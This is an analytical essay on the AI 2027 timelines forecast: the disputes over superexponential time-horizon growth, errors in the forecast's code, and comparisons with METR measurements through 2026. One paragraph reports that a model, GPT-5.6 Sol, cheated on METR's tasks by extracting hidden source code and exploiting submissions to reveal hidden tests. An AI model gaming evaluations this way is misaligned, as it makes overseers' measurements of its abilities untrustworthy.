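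The error in the research multiplier explains much of this, because it made each past doubling take too long. titotal gives the 80% horizon of GPT-3, released in mid-2020, as 2 seconds. To show the effect of the error, the table gives a hand calculation of what Lifland's central values imply for the same date.

| | Published code | Corrected code |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 12 seconds | 4 seconds |
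| Constant doubling time | 0.7 seconds | 0.1 seconds |

In the published code, the superexponential run is about 6 times too high and the exponential run about 3 times too low. After the correction, the superexponential run is about 2 times too high and the exponential run about 20 times too low. AI Futures Project reported the same reversal for its full model and added that "we got lucky", because nobody on the team had checked the curve's backcast before publication.

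The corrected exponential run fails the backcast because its doubling time of 4.5 months is too short. Going from 2 seconds in mid-2020 to 15 minutes in April 2025 takes 8.8 doublings, or one every 6.6 months, and an exponential curve with that doubling time would pass through both points exactly. The backcast is therefore evidence against exponential growth with a 4.5-month doubling time, unless the pace changed permanently in 2024. It isn't evidence against exponential growth in general, so it doesn't favor superexponential growth.

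AI Futures Project also warned against relying too much on backcasts, because METR's trend is a single noisy series that joins three sets of tasks with different properties. That warning applies equally to the improved fit of AI Futures Project's own curve.

An early backcast would probably have exposed the error, but the timelines model got little scrutiny. In the LessWrong discussion of blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, the AI 2027 team estimated that the model had received about 5% as much effort as the scenario. Almost none of the scenario's reviewers had looked at the model. The team had asked the FutureSearch forecasters mainly for input values, and nobody had raised the problems that titotal later found.

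Readers of the scenario saw a graph on which an accelerating curve matched METR's data well. titotal found that the graph showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which would have made the match look worse. According to the caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, but the simulation used 10%. Lifland confirmed that the curve was only a rough illustration and did not come from the simulation. He then plotted simulated runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027 and agreed that the graph was not representative of them, so its good match with the data was no evidence for the forecast.

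### How closely a forecast should follow sparse data

By this point the two sides agreed that the data could not determine the curve, but disagreed about what a forecaster should do next. titotal wanted a model to have either strong theoretical support or a good match with existing data before anyone bases decisions on it. Even a simplified formula for superexponential growth with AI assistance has six parameters, and the full time-horizon-extension method has about nine. titotal argued that with 11 data points, a more complicated model is often worse.

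The authors chose most of those numbers rather than fitting them to the data, so this isn't overfitting in the usual sense, but there were too few data points to correct a bad choice.

Lifland again defended adjusting a fitted curve by intuition, and AI Futures Project later gave the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school. The benefits of a law degree come over decades, so the choice depends on when AI might transform the job market. A person who refuses to estimate that date still acts as if it were near or far. The group thinks combining intuition with a model is better than using intuition alone.

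In the comments on titotal's post, Ben West asked which less flawed model people should use instead. Gregory Lewis suggested using many models, including some in which progress slows or stops, and giving the AI 2027 model very little weight. Another commenter argued that a bad formal model can be worse than none, citing the economist Paul Samuelson's forecasts that Soviet output would overtake American output. titotal recommended plans that work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland basically agreed, but said that such plans are hard to make without at least a rough idea of how likely each outcome is.

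Lifland's argument is a good reason to build and publish a model. Readers can then replace the assumptions they doubt, as *The practical value of flawed models* did by setting the probability of superexponential growth to about zero. The argument is a weaker reason to trust the dates. When several curves fit the data equally well, the simulation mostly returns the probabilities the forecasters gave it, and running it thousands of times adds no evidence about which curve is right.

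Mowshowitz thought much of the dispute was about how closely calculations and graphs must match past data. He welcomed the challenge but thought titotal demanded a very close match throughout and went too far in several places. That complaint is reasonable for the backcasts, because the early measurements are noisy. It is less convincing for the growth curve, where titotal also asked for a reason to prefer this curve to others that match the past equally well. METR's measurements were not enough to justify that choice, so the case for the curve had to rest on arguments about why it might become easier to extend the length of tasks AI could do.

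## Arguments for acceleration that do not rest on the data

METR's measurements alone give little support for superexponential growth. Hilton thinks it unreasonable to put more than about 5% on a superexponential fit to them, as he explains in his LessWrong posts, *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*. AI Futures Project mostly agrees that the data provide little evidence for acceleration, but thinks they also provide little evidence against it. Lifland said on AXRP that his belief in eventual acceleration is "not really sensitive to the past data". He relies on two arguments, one about what a time horizon measures and one about the skills that long tasks require.

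### The argument from an infinite horizon

The first argument has four premises:

1. One day there will be an AI that is better than people at coding tasks of every length.
2. That AI will succeed at least 80% of the time however long the task is, so its 80% horizon will be infinite.
3. Companies will need only a finite amount of effective compute to build it.
4. A horizon that doubles at a constant pace is still finite after any finite amount of effective compute.

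If all four are true, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues made nearly the same argument in a passage that AI Futures Project quotes. They explained that an infinite horizon requires only an AI that can do tasks "that take humans an arbitrarily long length of time", not an all-powerful one. They still fitted a plain exponential to their data.

Lifland and Jurkovic originally doubted the second premise. In a supplement passage that titotal quotes, they pointed out that METR grades AIs on how often they succeed, not on whether they do better than people. The horizon therefore stays finite if the success rate keeps falling as tasks get longer, as it does for METR's human testers. By December 2025, AI Futures Project had come to think an infinite horizon was more likely.

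Some of the disagreement comes from two readings of "horizon". AI Futures Project defines a task's length as the time it takes people who succeed at it. Others treat length as a stand-in for the task's difficulty, such as the number of steps it involves. An infinite horizon sounds absurd on the difficulty reading, because some tasks will be too difficult for any AI. On the human-time reading, an AI only has to be able to do every task that people can do to have an infinite horizon. A commenter on AI Futures Project's blog argued that people similarly have an infinite horizon on the tasks that field mice can do, because people can do mental tasks that a mouse couldn't do in any amount of time. AI Futures Project prefers the human-time reading because METR measures human time, and because it hasn't seen a precise definition of difficulty that extends to very capable AIs.

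Its definition also requires the AI to be as fast as the typical programmer who does similar work at an AI company, while using only a proportional share of the company's computing power. titotal had objected that a person could achieve a great deal in an enormous number of years, but under this definition the AI would also get a thousand years of working time for a thousand-year task.

AI Futures Project considers three ways in which the success rate of a very capable AI could change with task length:

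- It rises, because longer tasks give the AI more time and computing power. The 80% horizon is infinite.
- It falls but levels off above 80%. The 80% horizon is again infinite.
- It falls below 80%, but only for extremely long tasks. The 80% horizon is finite but enormous.

AI Futures Project thinks the finite case is much less likely than the other two but doesn't rule it out. METR's S-shaped curve allows only the finite case, because the success rate it predicts always falls toward zero as tasks get longer. The horizon could become infinite only if the curve flattened completely or METR replaced it with a different one.

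Lifland tested the idea on an imaginary AI that works like a company's human coders but 100 times faster. In the time a person needs for one attempt at a task, this AI could make 100. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^100

An AI with only a 2% chance of success per attempt has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. An AI fast enough to make a million attempts would reach 80% with a chance of 1.6 in a million per attempt. Lifland said the exercise made him more confident in infinite horizons. But the calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the AI can tell when one has succeeded, and both assumptions are doubtful for long projects. A coder who misunderstands what a project is for may fail the same way 100 times. Successes are also hard to recognise when feedback is poor, which was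 one of Lifland's main reasons for a high threshold.

### Objections to an infinite horizon

A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog called superexponential trends "unphysical". The physicist argued that any AI is a finite system, so its horizon might grow from 100 years to 10,000 but would always be finite. Chess engines, for example, are far better than people and still improving at about the same rate as before, yet their ratings are finite and they don't solve infinitely long puzzles.

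A chess engine that can solve every puzzle a grandmaster could solve, however long the grandmaster needs, has an infinite time horizon when the horizon is measured in human time. Its rating can still rise steadily, because only the comparison with human time has stopped being useful, so the chess example is less damaging than it looks. AI Futures Project expects something similar for AI in general. It thinks Epoch AI's index of overall AI capability will rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, which corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

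Kokotajlo answered the physicist with a toy model in which people and AIs both make steady progress the longer they work on a task. A person's performance after time t is P + p × t, and an AI's is Q + q × t. The AI starts ahead, because it knows more, but improves more slowly. The person catches up at

t = (Q − P)/(p − q)

and this is the AI's horizon. Suppose the AI starts 10 points ahead and a person gains 1 point an hour. If the AI gains half a point an hour, its horizon is 20 hours. At 0.9 points an hour the horizon is 100 hours, at 0.99 it is 1,000 hours, and at 1 point an hour the person never catches up.

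The physicist replied that performance doesn't rise in a straight line, because an AI's results usually improve with the logarithm of the computing power it uses, and both AIs and people eventually reach a ceiling. Kokotajlo agreed that both lines level off but said the model gives the same qualitative result with curved lines. That seems right, since the horizon is infinite whenever the AI's line stays above the person's.

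However, Kokotajlo's toy model produces a different curve from the one in the forecast. If the AI's rate of improvement rises steadily toward the person's, the horizon follows the simple hyperbola that fitted METR's data poorly. The model is therefore a reason to expect the horizon to become infinite at some point, but not to expect each doubling to take 10% less time than the last.

METR's data give very unstable estimates of the task length at which an AI falls behind people. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* proposes defining the horizon as the task length at which an AI's success rate drops below that of METR's human testers. By that definition, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is 444 billion minutes, or about 3.7 million work-years. If people with better incentives did about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, the horizon would be 35.9 minutes. The article doesn't take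 the larger figure literally and treats it as a sign that METR needs better data on people. It also suggests that METR's own horizons, which use a fixed success rate, probably grow exponentially, and that only horizons relative to human performance grow faster. The AI 2027 forecast extends METR's horizons at a fixed 80% success rate.

If even a superintelligent AI has a finite horizon, AI Futures Project finds it harder to say whether growth would be superexponential, but sketches an argument that it might be. First, estimate by other means when superintelligence will arrive, and guess that its horizon will be a million or a billion years. If exponential growth can't reach that horizon by then, growth must be faster than exponential. But with a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the horizon would grow from 15 minutes to a million work-years by August 2037, even without AI's help with research.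 With METR's long-run doubling time of 7 months, it would reach a million work-years in 2044. This version of the argument therefore works only for someone who already expects superintelligence before then, so it can't be an independent reason for early dates.

All of this assumes that progress continues until a superhuman AI exists. The physicist expected exponential growth to continue well past human level and then slow as the easy improvements in algorithms ran out. An AI safety researcher, commenting on AI Futures Project's response to titotal, thought superintelligence more likely than not needs at least one more breakthrough, because current AIs are still weak at working independently over long periods. The timing of a breakthrough could be very uncertain, which would make the range of dates much wider.

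### From "eventually" to 10% per doubling

Even if the horizon does become infinite one day, we can infer little from that about how fast it will grow in the next few years. The table shows when it becomes infinite and when it reaches Lifland's ten-year threshold at different shrink rates. As in the April forecast, the horizon starts at 15 minutes and the doubling time at 4.5 months. The table leaves out AI's help with research and the other adjustments.

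| Shrink rate | Horizon becomes infinite | Horizon reaches 10 work-years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant doubling time) | never | May 2031 |
| 0.01 | October 2062 | November 2030 |
| 0.02 | January 2044 | July 2030 |
| 0.05 | October 2032 | June 2029 |
| 0.10 | January 2029 | April 2028 |

The infinite-horizon argument rules out only the first row. With a shrink rate of 0.01, growth is superexponential, but the horizon reaches ten years only six months earlier than with a constant doubling time. Lifland told AXRP that at such a low rate there aren't enough doublings for the effect to build up. The horizon could also double at a constant pace until it reached ten years and only then accelerate. It would still become infinite, but the superhuman coder wouldn't arrive any sooner.

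AI Futures Project admits that growth could stay close to exponential until just before the infinite point, but it considers such a sudden change unlikely and expects the acceleration to become noticeable earlier. A commenter in the discussion of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* expected growth to stay exponential until the last few doublings. A gradual change seems more natural, but "gradual" could describe any of the lower rows of the table.

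Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Lifland whether a curve based on different intuitions would be just as legitimate if it also fitted the past but became infinite in 2045. Lifland said that forecasts will have to depend on people's intuitions until people agree on a trend and on how to extend it. He said it was "very hard to set the shape of the superexponential", and thought this was one of the two biggest limitations of forecasting with time horizons, along with disagreement about the threshold.

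### Skills that carry over to longer tasks

The other argument is about the skills an AI needs for long and short tasks. AI Futures Project describes a long project as a loop in which a person breaks the project into parts, tries one, moves on if it works, and otherwise tries again or changes the plan. Doing this well requires planning, a sense of which directions are promising, and the ability to notice and correct mistakes. A person uses these skills repeatedly during a project, and they are much the same from one project to another. Short tasks depend more on specialised knowledge, and knowing one fact or technique often doesn't help with a different task.

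AIs should improve more suddenly at long tasks than at short ones, because the same improvement helps with many long tasks at once. Doubling the time horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 should take less progress than doubling it from 1 minute to 2. Lifland told AXRP that an AI able to do a 100-year task would already have nearly all the skills needed for a 500-year task, but that he had trouble stating the idea rigorously.

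His extreme examples are convincing, because it is hard to name a skill that a 2,000-year project requires and a 1,000-year project doesn't. But the forecast's curve applies the same 10% reduction to every doubling, including the one from 15 minutes to 30. By that rule, going from one month to two should take only about 63% as much progress as going from one day to two. Lifland and Jurkovic thought that, for people, the gap in difficulty was smaller at longer lengths, but they weren't sure this was true of AIs, which had relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

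titotal doubted that long tasks get easier in this way even for people, and doubted it much more for AIs. An amateur can do a one-week job by following tutorials and copying code, but a one-year job takes someone with years of experience. Today's language models learn from huge numbers of examples, and far fewer examples exist of long projects than of short ones. Each doubling could then become harder. titotal had no experience of AI labs and warned readers not to rely on this opinion, but wanted the authors to find a real measure of difficulty to support their claim.

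The disagreement depends on whether AIs can learn to manage long projects by practising on shorter ones. If they can, the shortage of year-long examples matters little, because a year-long project is largely made of shorter pieces. But the shortage could slow them down more and more if they need a lot of training at each new length, a possibility Lifland and Jurkovic mentioned in the original supplement. Lifland's later defence partly assumes the answer, because he notes that the doublings that depend on planning skills must eventually take less effective compute if horizons become infinite. This argument therefore isn't fully independent of the first one.

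Lifland's blind estimates of difficulty are the closest thing to a measurement. They imply that between hours and weeks, each doubling of the time horizon takes about 7% less progress than the one before, and between weeks and years, about 30% less (d of 0.93 and 0.7 in the later models' notation). In working time, going from 1 week to 4 weeks takes about two thirds as much progress as going from 1 hour to 4 hours. Going from 1 year to 4 years takes about 13% as much as going from 1 week to 4 weeks.

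Lifland based these estimates on his own experience of coding. He expected strong acceleration to begin with projects that take somewhere between weeks and months, and was more confident about projects that take years. He called the estimates weak evidence, but substantial compared with the little else available. They come from one person who already believed in acceleration, and nobody has tested them on AIs doing projects of those lengths.

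These estimates and the April curve's steady 10% give nearly the same date for Lifland's ten-year threshold. Suppose each doubling is 7% shorter than the last up to a horizon of two work-weeks, and 30% shorter after that. Starting from 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, the horizon reaches ten years after about 37 months, the same as with a steady 10%. It reaches Jurkovic's 240 hours after about 33 months, compared with 29 at a steady 10%. If the change comes at one week or four weeks instead, the ten-year date shifts by only about two months.

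Lifland's more careful intuitions give almost the same date as his original forecast, but they make it depend even more on horizons that nobody has measured. The last 8 of the 16 doublings would take less than 8 months, and nearly all of them are beyond the length of METR's longest tasks. For his later model, Lifland kept a single shrink rate close to the lower estimate, partly because a rate of 0.30 seemed too aggressive compared with other trends.

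### The authors' later view

AI Futures Project withdrew its argument that shorter release delays supported acceleration after titotal showed that they pointed to slower growth. It noted that the flawed argument had appeared only in a footnote. If delays had shrunk steadily since 2019, correcting for them would make the trend less steep but leave its shape unchanged. If they had shrunk mostly after GPT-4, the correction would mainly slow the latest doublings, which are the ones that made growth seem to accelerate. titotal cautioned that the result depends on the real delays, which are mostly unknown.

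Its confidence in acceleration still rose. It agreed with titotal that its thinking had been underdeveloped when it published the forecast, but concluded that 45% had been too little weight for superexponential growth, even though its new model gave later dates overall. In an AXRP interview published in August 2026, Lifland put the probability at about 90%, with a wide range for the strength of the acceleration. Part of that 90% covers curves that would be hard to distinguish from an exponential before a superhuman coder arrives, so it isn't directly comparable to the original 45%, which was all on a shrink rate of 0.10.

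Lifland also described a sign that would support his view. If AIs are getting better at managing long tasks, their success rates should fall less steeply as tasks get longer, which would make METR's S-shaped curves flatter. He said that this was "maybe not happening yet". A flatter curve would increase the ratio between a model's 50% and 80% horizons. In the discussion of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, one participant listed this ratio for OpenAI's models and saw no consistent trend: 3.5 for an early version of GPT-3.5, 5.5 for GPT-4, 6.8 for o1, 4.4 for o3 and 5.2 for GPT-5. The post's author replied that the curves of OpenAI's models had become flatter by a statistically significant amount (p of about 0.04), but agreed that the trend across companies was noisy. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest ratio of all, 10.6, though some people doubted its unusually long 50% horizon.

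## How later models compare with the predicted curve

Models released from April 2025 onward were the first test of Kokotajlo's prediction of superexponential growth. Early comparisons were confusing because they used the illustrative graph on the *AI 2027* website instead of the simulation.

### The graph that readers saw

The AI Futures Project later explained that it had chosen the curve on this graph so that a superhuman coder would arrive at about the right point in the story. Using a shrink rate of 15% instead of the simulation's 10% was also a crude way to account for AI's help with research.

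The curve also contained an error that the group found well after titotal's critique. The code made each doubling of the logarithm of the horizon 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon. The logarithm counts doublings, so it doubles when a horizon goes from 4 doublings above some starting unit to 8, a 16-fold increase. The published curve therefore rose too fast in 2025, although it reached a similar point at the start of 2027. titotal had already noticed that the doubling time on the graph fell by far more than 15%, from about a year and a half for 8 to 16 seconds to only a year for 16 to 30 seconds.

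The authors told titotal that they had left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off the graph because those models' horizons were too short to be meaningful. He asked why GPT-3's 2-second horizon was meaningless if GPT-3.5's 8-second horizon was not.

In April 2025, METR published time horizons for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, said that they "land on the faster curve we predicted". Kokotajlo called the new data consistent with the superexponential prediction, but said it was "way too early to call". titotal objected that a match with an illustration was no evidence for the forecast.

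AI Futures Project apologised for the graph but replied that "we understated our case". The simulation's central run had lower horizons in 2025 than the graph did, so the new models would have looked even better against the real forecast. This is correct, but it supports only the claim that progress was fast. The group said the new results were minor evidence, mostly about the speed of doubling rather than superexponential growth.

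The graph's steep curve made the forecast look worse than it was when GPT-5 came out in August 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, up from 20 for o3. A commenter there called this strong evidence against the superexponential model, because the graph showed 4 hours for the end of the year. The simulation's own superexponential curve gives only about 65 minutes for that date, before any help from AI.

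### The 80% horizons

A fairer test compares METR's measurements with curves that leave out AI's help with research. In the next table, each curve starts at 15 minutes in March 2025, and all figures are 80% horizons in minutes.

| Model | Constant 7 months | Constant 4.5 months | 4.5 months, each doubling 10% shorter | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 17 | 17 | 17 | 20 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 25 | 32 | 33 | 25 |
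| Claude Opus 4.5 (December 2025) | 37 | 60 | 65 | 27 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 54 | 111 | 141 | about 186 |

Dating a model a month earlier or later changes the predictions in its row by about 10 to 25%.

All three curves give 17 minutes for o3, so the result that caused the excitement could not have distinguished between them. GPT-5 was on the slow trend, and Claude Opus 4.5 fell below all three curves. Four months later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was above all of them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam's November 2026 critique, gives Mythos Preview an even longer 80% horizon of 4 hours. Someone who checked the forecast at the end of 2025 would have concluded that growth was slower than METR's long-run trend, but by the following spring they would have concluded that it was faster.

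AI Futures Project calculated its own doubling times from GPT-5, using a horizon of 26 minutes. It got about 7 months when counting from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and about 4 months when counting from the forecast's publication at the start of April. The second calculation treats the period from publication to GPT-5's release as 3.2 months, but it lasted slightly more than 4, and correcting this gives a doubling time of about 5.3 months. Even then, the estimate from this one model is about 5 or 7 months, depending on the starting date.

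Adding AI's help with research changes the comparison a little. With the corrected formula and Lifland's central values, the shrinking curve gives 3.2 hours for April 2026, almost exactly what METR measured for Mythos Preview. But the same run gives 75 minutes for December 2025, nearly three times the measured value for Claude Opus 4.5.

### The 50% horizons on one set of tasks

The jump between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview is partly due to a change in METR's tasks. The first three measurements in the table use METR's original task set, and the last uses a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1, which METR (2026) introduced in January. The new set has 31 tasks that take people at least 8 hours, up from 14. METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 and estimated the rest.

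METR re-estimated 14 models on the new tasks, so they can be compared on one scale, though using 50% horizons. The two kinds of horizon have grown at nearly the same pace over the long run, so the next table applies the same three growth rates to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of 60 minutes. METR's confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Model | Constant 7 months | Constant 4.5 months | 4.5 months, each doubling 10% shorter | Measured |
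|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 66 | 70 | 70 | 121 (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | 98 | 130 | 130 | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 146 | 240 | 260 | 320 (170 to 729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 178 | 327 | 379 | about 720 (318 to 3,960) |

In January, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt much too conservative.

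On this scale, every model is above all three curves, and the 7-month prediction is below each model's interval. The starting value is also uncertain (32 to 106 minutes), so no single model's result rules out the 7-month trend. But four consecutive results above it make it unlikely that growth continued at 7 months per doubling after early 2025.

The later models' results provide almost no evidence about whether the doubling time was shrinking. For Claude Opus 4.5, the two faster curves differ by 20 minutes, while the interval around METR's estimate is more than 9 hours wide. In March 2026, METR also corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' time horizons. The correction lowered some of them by 20%. A cut of that size would put Claude Opus 4.5 at 256 minutes, between the two faster curves.

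Claude Opus 4.5 is slightly ahead of the forecast's curves at a 50% success rate and far behind them at 80%, because its success rate falls unusually slowly as tasks get longer. The 80% comparison is more relevant because the forecast uses 80% horizons, but it is also less reliable.

### What the new doubling times show

Time Horizon 1.1 also changed METR's estimates of the doubling time:

| Models included | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
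|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure hardly moved, partly because METR kept the old estimates for the models before GPT-4. Growth looks faster in the recent periods because the new tasks lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different mix of difficulty and so reflected a slightly different trend. GPT-5 itself hadn't changed, but its horizon rose by more than the 27% difference between the constant and shrinking 4.5-month curves in April 2026.

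The doubling time is shorter when measured from a later starting year. Superexponential growth would produce a drop like this, but the drop is steeper than the forecast's curve predicts. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the last and the doubling time had reached 4.5 months in March 2025, the average up to the end of 2025 would be about 5.4 months measured from March 2023 and 4.8 months measured from March 2024, a drop of about 10%. METR's figures drop by about a third on both sets of tasks. A single change to a faster trend around 2024 would produce a drop closer to METR's, and so could noise in a handful of models.

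### When the curves would separate

The curve with a constant doubling time of 4.5 months and the curve whose doubling time starts at 4.5 months and shrinks stay close together for more than a year, then separate quickly. The table gives the 80% time horizons on both curves, without any speedup from AI helping with research.

| Date | Constant | Each doubling 10% shorter | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
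| April 2026 | 1.9 hours | 2.4 hours | 1.3 |
| October 2026 | 4.7 hours | 9.2 hours | 2.0 |
| March 2027 | 10 hours | 38 hours | 3.7 |
| August 2027 | 22 hours | 225 hours | 10 |

One model's result can't distinguish between two curves that differ by a factor of two, because the measurements are too uncertain. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 extends to 2.3 times the central estimate, and its interval for Claude Opus 4.6 extends to more than 5 times. Combining results from several models would reduce the uncertainty, but a clear answer probably won't come before spring or summer 2027.

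Even this is optimistic, because the 4.5-month figure can be changed. A constant doubling time of 3.6 months fits both the 15 minutes of March 2025 and the 3.1 hours of Mythos Preview. So does a doubling time that starts at 4.1 months and shrinks by 10% with each doubling. The two curves reach 26 and 84 hours by March 2027, about a threefold difference, and differ more than sixfold by June 2027. Only the second curve becomes infinite, in the summer of 2028.

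METR's tasks were already too easy by the time the curves began to separate. The *February 2026 progress report* described the new task collection as "nearly saturated". METR added Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in May, and the tracker has since carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A 50% horizon of 16 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 3 hours, which was Mythos Preview's level. To distinguish an 80% horizon of 26 hours from one of 84 hours, METR would need many tasks that take people weeks.

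Cheating has also made time horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it used exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts, so the choice of scoring rule could matter more than the choice between growth curves.

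In November 2026, METR released *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, including Nikola Jurkovic, who co-wrote the original forecast. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising *MIT Technology Review*, reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially while judgement lagged behind coding. For example, AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

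### Three causes that look alike

Even if longer tasks showed that the doubling time was shrinking, that wouldn't confirm the forecast's curve, because the doubling time can shrink for two reasons. It equals the amount of progress a doubling requires divided by the amount of progress made each month. Inherent superexponential growth reduces the progress required, while AI's help with research increases the progress made each month. If the doubling time fell from 4 months to 2, METR's graph would look the same whether each doubling required half as much progress or research had become twice as fast.

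A third possibility is a lasting, one-time increase in the growth rate. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum analysis of the January update, argues that the recent pace comes from companies rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning (training by reward), which Kwa and colleagues had already suggested as a cause. On this view, growth will probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this training uses a sizable share of the computing budget and can no longer be scaled up so quickly. A few years of data that included the switch to the faster trend would look superexponential.

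The three explanations imply different futures. Inherent acceleration would continue as horizons got longer, even if research stayed at the same speed. Acceleration from AI's help would continue only if better AI kept speeding up research. A one-time change would bring no further acceleration.

Evidence about the speed of research has to come from inside the companies. From August to October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty, but was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause.

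If that is right, AI's help alone could nearly halve the doubling time at Anthropic, even without inherent superexponential growth. It would also mean that the correction to the forecast's research multiplier lowered it slightly too much for 2026. With the corrected formula, Lifland's central runs reach about 1.2 to 1.5 times the 2024 pace of progress by October 2026, depending on the growth curve, compared with about 1.5 to 3.2 times in the published code.

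But the finding is disputed, and outsiders can't check most of it, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. Naam notes that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano could explain much of the acceleration by faster growth in spending and other inputs. Mowshowitz revisited the argument about a one-time change in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He wrote that someone looking only at public models could still claim a single jump at Mythos and no change in the rate of progress, but he thought Anthropic's unreleased models ruled this out.

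A better test for inherent acceleration would compare horizons with a separate measure of capability instead of the calendar. Epoch AI's capability index could be that measure, since AI Futures Project expects no inherent acceleration in it. If longer horizons are easier to double, each doubling should take fewer points on the index than the one before. Naam reports a rule of thumb that an 80% horizon doubles with about every 5 points. If each doubling instead took 10% fewer points than the last (a shrink rate of 0.10), a doubling that took 5 points at a 15-minute horizon would take about 3.4 points at 3 hours. A constant 5 points per doubling would therefore be evidence against inherent acceleration in this range, but the rule is too rough to settle the question.

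The rule also gives an example of why matching the predicted curve on a given date is little evidence that growth is accelerating. Naam uses it to estimate an 80% horizon for OpenAI's latest models that works out to about 9 hours in autumn 2026. This is almost exactly where the forecast's plain superexponential curve would be, even though the rule assumes that doublings don't get easier.

### Progress on real research tasks

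A model's time horizon on METR's tasks can stay on the forecast's curve while AI's usefulness in real research falls behind. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some direct evidence about that usefulness. Between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

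Drawing METR's type of S-shaped curve through the middle of each range gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling time of 5 months, close to the forecast's starting value. At 80% reliability, the horizon barely grows, from 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. These 80% figures are very rough because they extend the curves far below the two-hour tasks, and the mix of tasks may have changed. But Naam, who adjusted OpenAI's data for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, also gets about 16 minutes. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario would suggest.

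The difference arises because the success rate fell less steeply with task length in October than in March. Lifland had named this flattening as evidence for eventual acceleration, but it also slows the growth of the 80% horizon, which his forecast uses.

Naam estimates that METR-style horizons are now 33 times as long as the tasks OpenAI's agents complete with 80% reliability, and 41 times as long as those Google's agents complete. Lifland's threshold allowed for a gap of about 20 times between METR's tasks and real work, so gaps of this size are not very surprising. A growing gap would matter more, because a fixed allowance is enough only if horizons on real work double as fast as horizons on METR's tasks.

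### How the authors graded AI 2027

Kokotajlo and his co-authors have also compared the AI 2027 scenario as a whole with what happened. For each measurable prediction, they estimate how fast events have moved relative to the scenario. In mid-2026 they put the overall pace at about 70 to 90% of the scenario's, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. Kokotajlo summarized this as 75%.

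They thought the early 2026 chapter, about the automation of coding, was very accurate, but that the mid-2026 predictions were further off. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and leading American companies had not reached the level of security in the story. AI's speed-up of research was also further behind the scenario than most other measures. This was partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, which put the actual starting point below the scenario's. Mowshowitz interpreted METR's later findings at Anthropic very differently and put the acceleration several months ahead of AI 2027.

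The grade depends on which measures are used. The 2026 version dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which were old by then. One of them was a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified. In August 2025, a commenter in tdo's thread pointed out that the best model had reached only 75%.

Progress at 75% of the pace in AI 2027 means that events happen later than in the scenario, but the figure doesn't show whether progress is accelerating. If the forecast's superexponential curve ran at three quarters of its speed, the first doubling would take 6 months instead of 4.5, and the time horizon would still become infinite, though not until early 2030. A reader who accepts the 75% figure but expects exponential growth would get a much later date from the same data.

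## How the authors' later forecasting models treat acceleration

How much later that date would be depends on the model, and the authors have replaced theirs. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) uses one simulation instead of the two methods used in April. Its main coding milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is a lower bar than the superhuman coder, because the AI doesn't have to outdo a workforce 30 times faster and 30 times larger.

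### A target measured in effective compute

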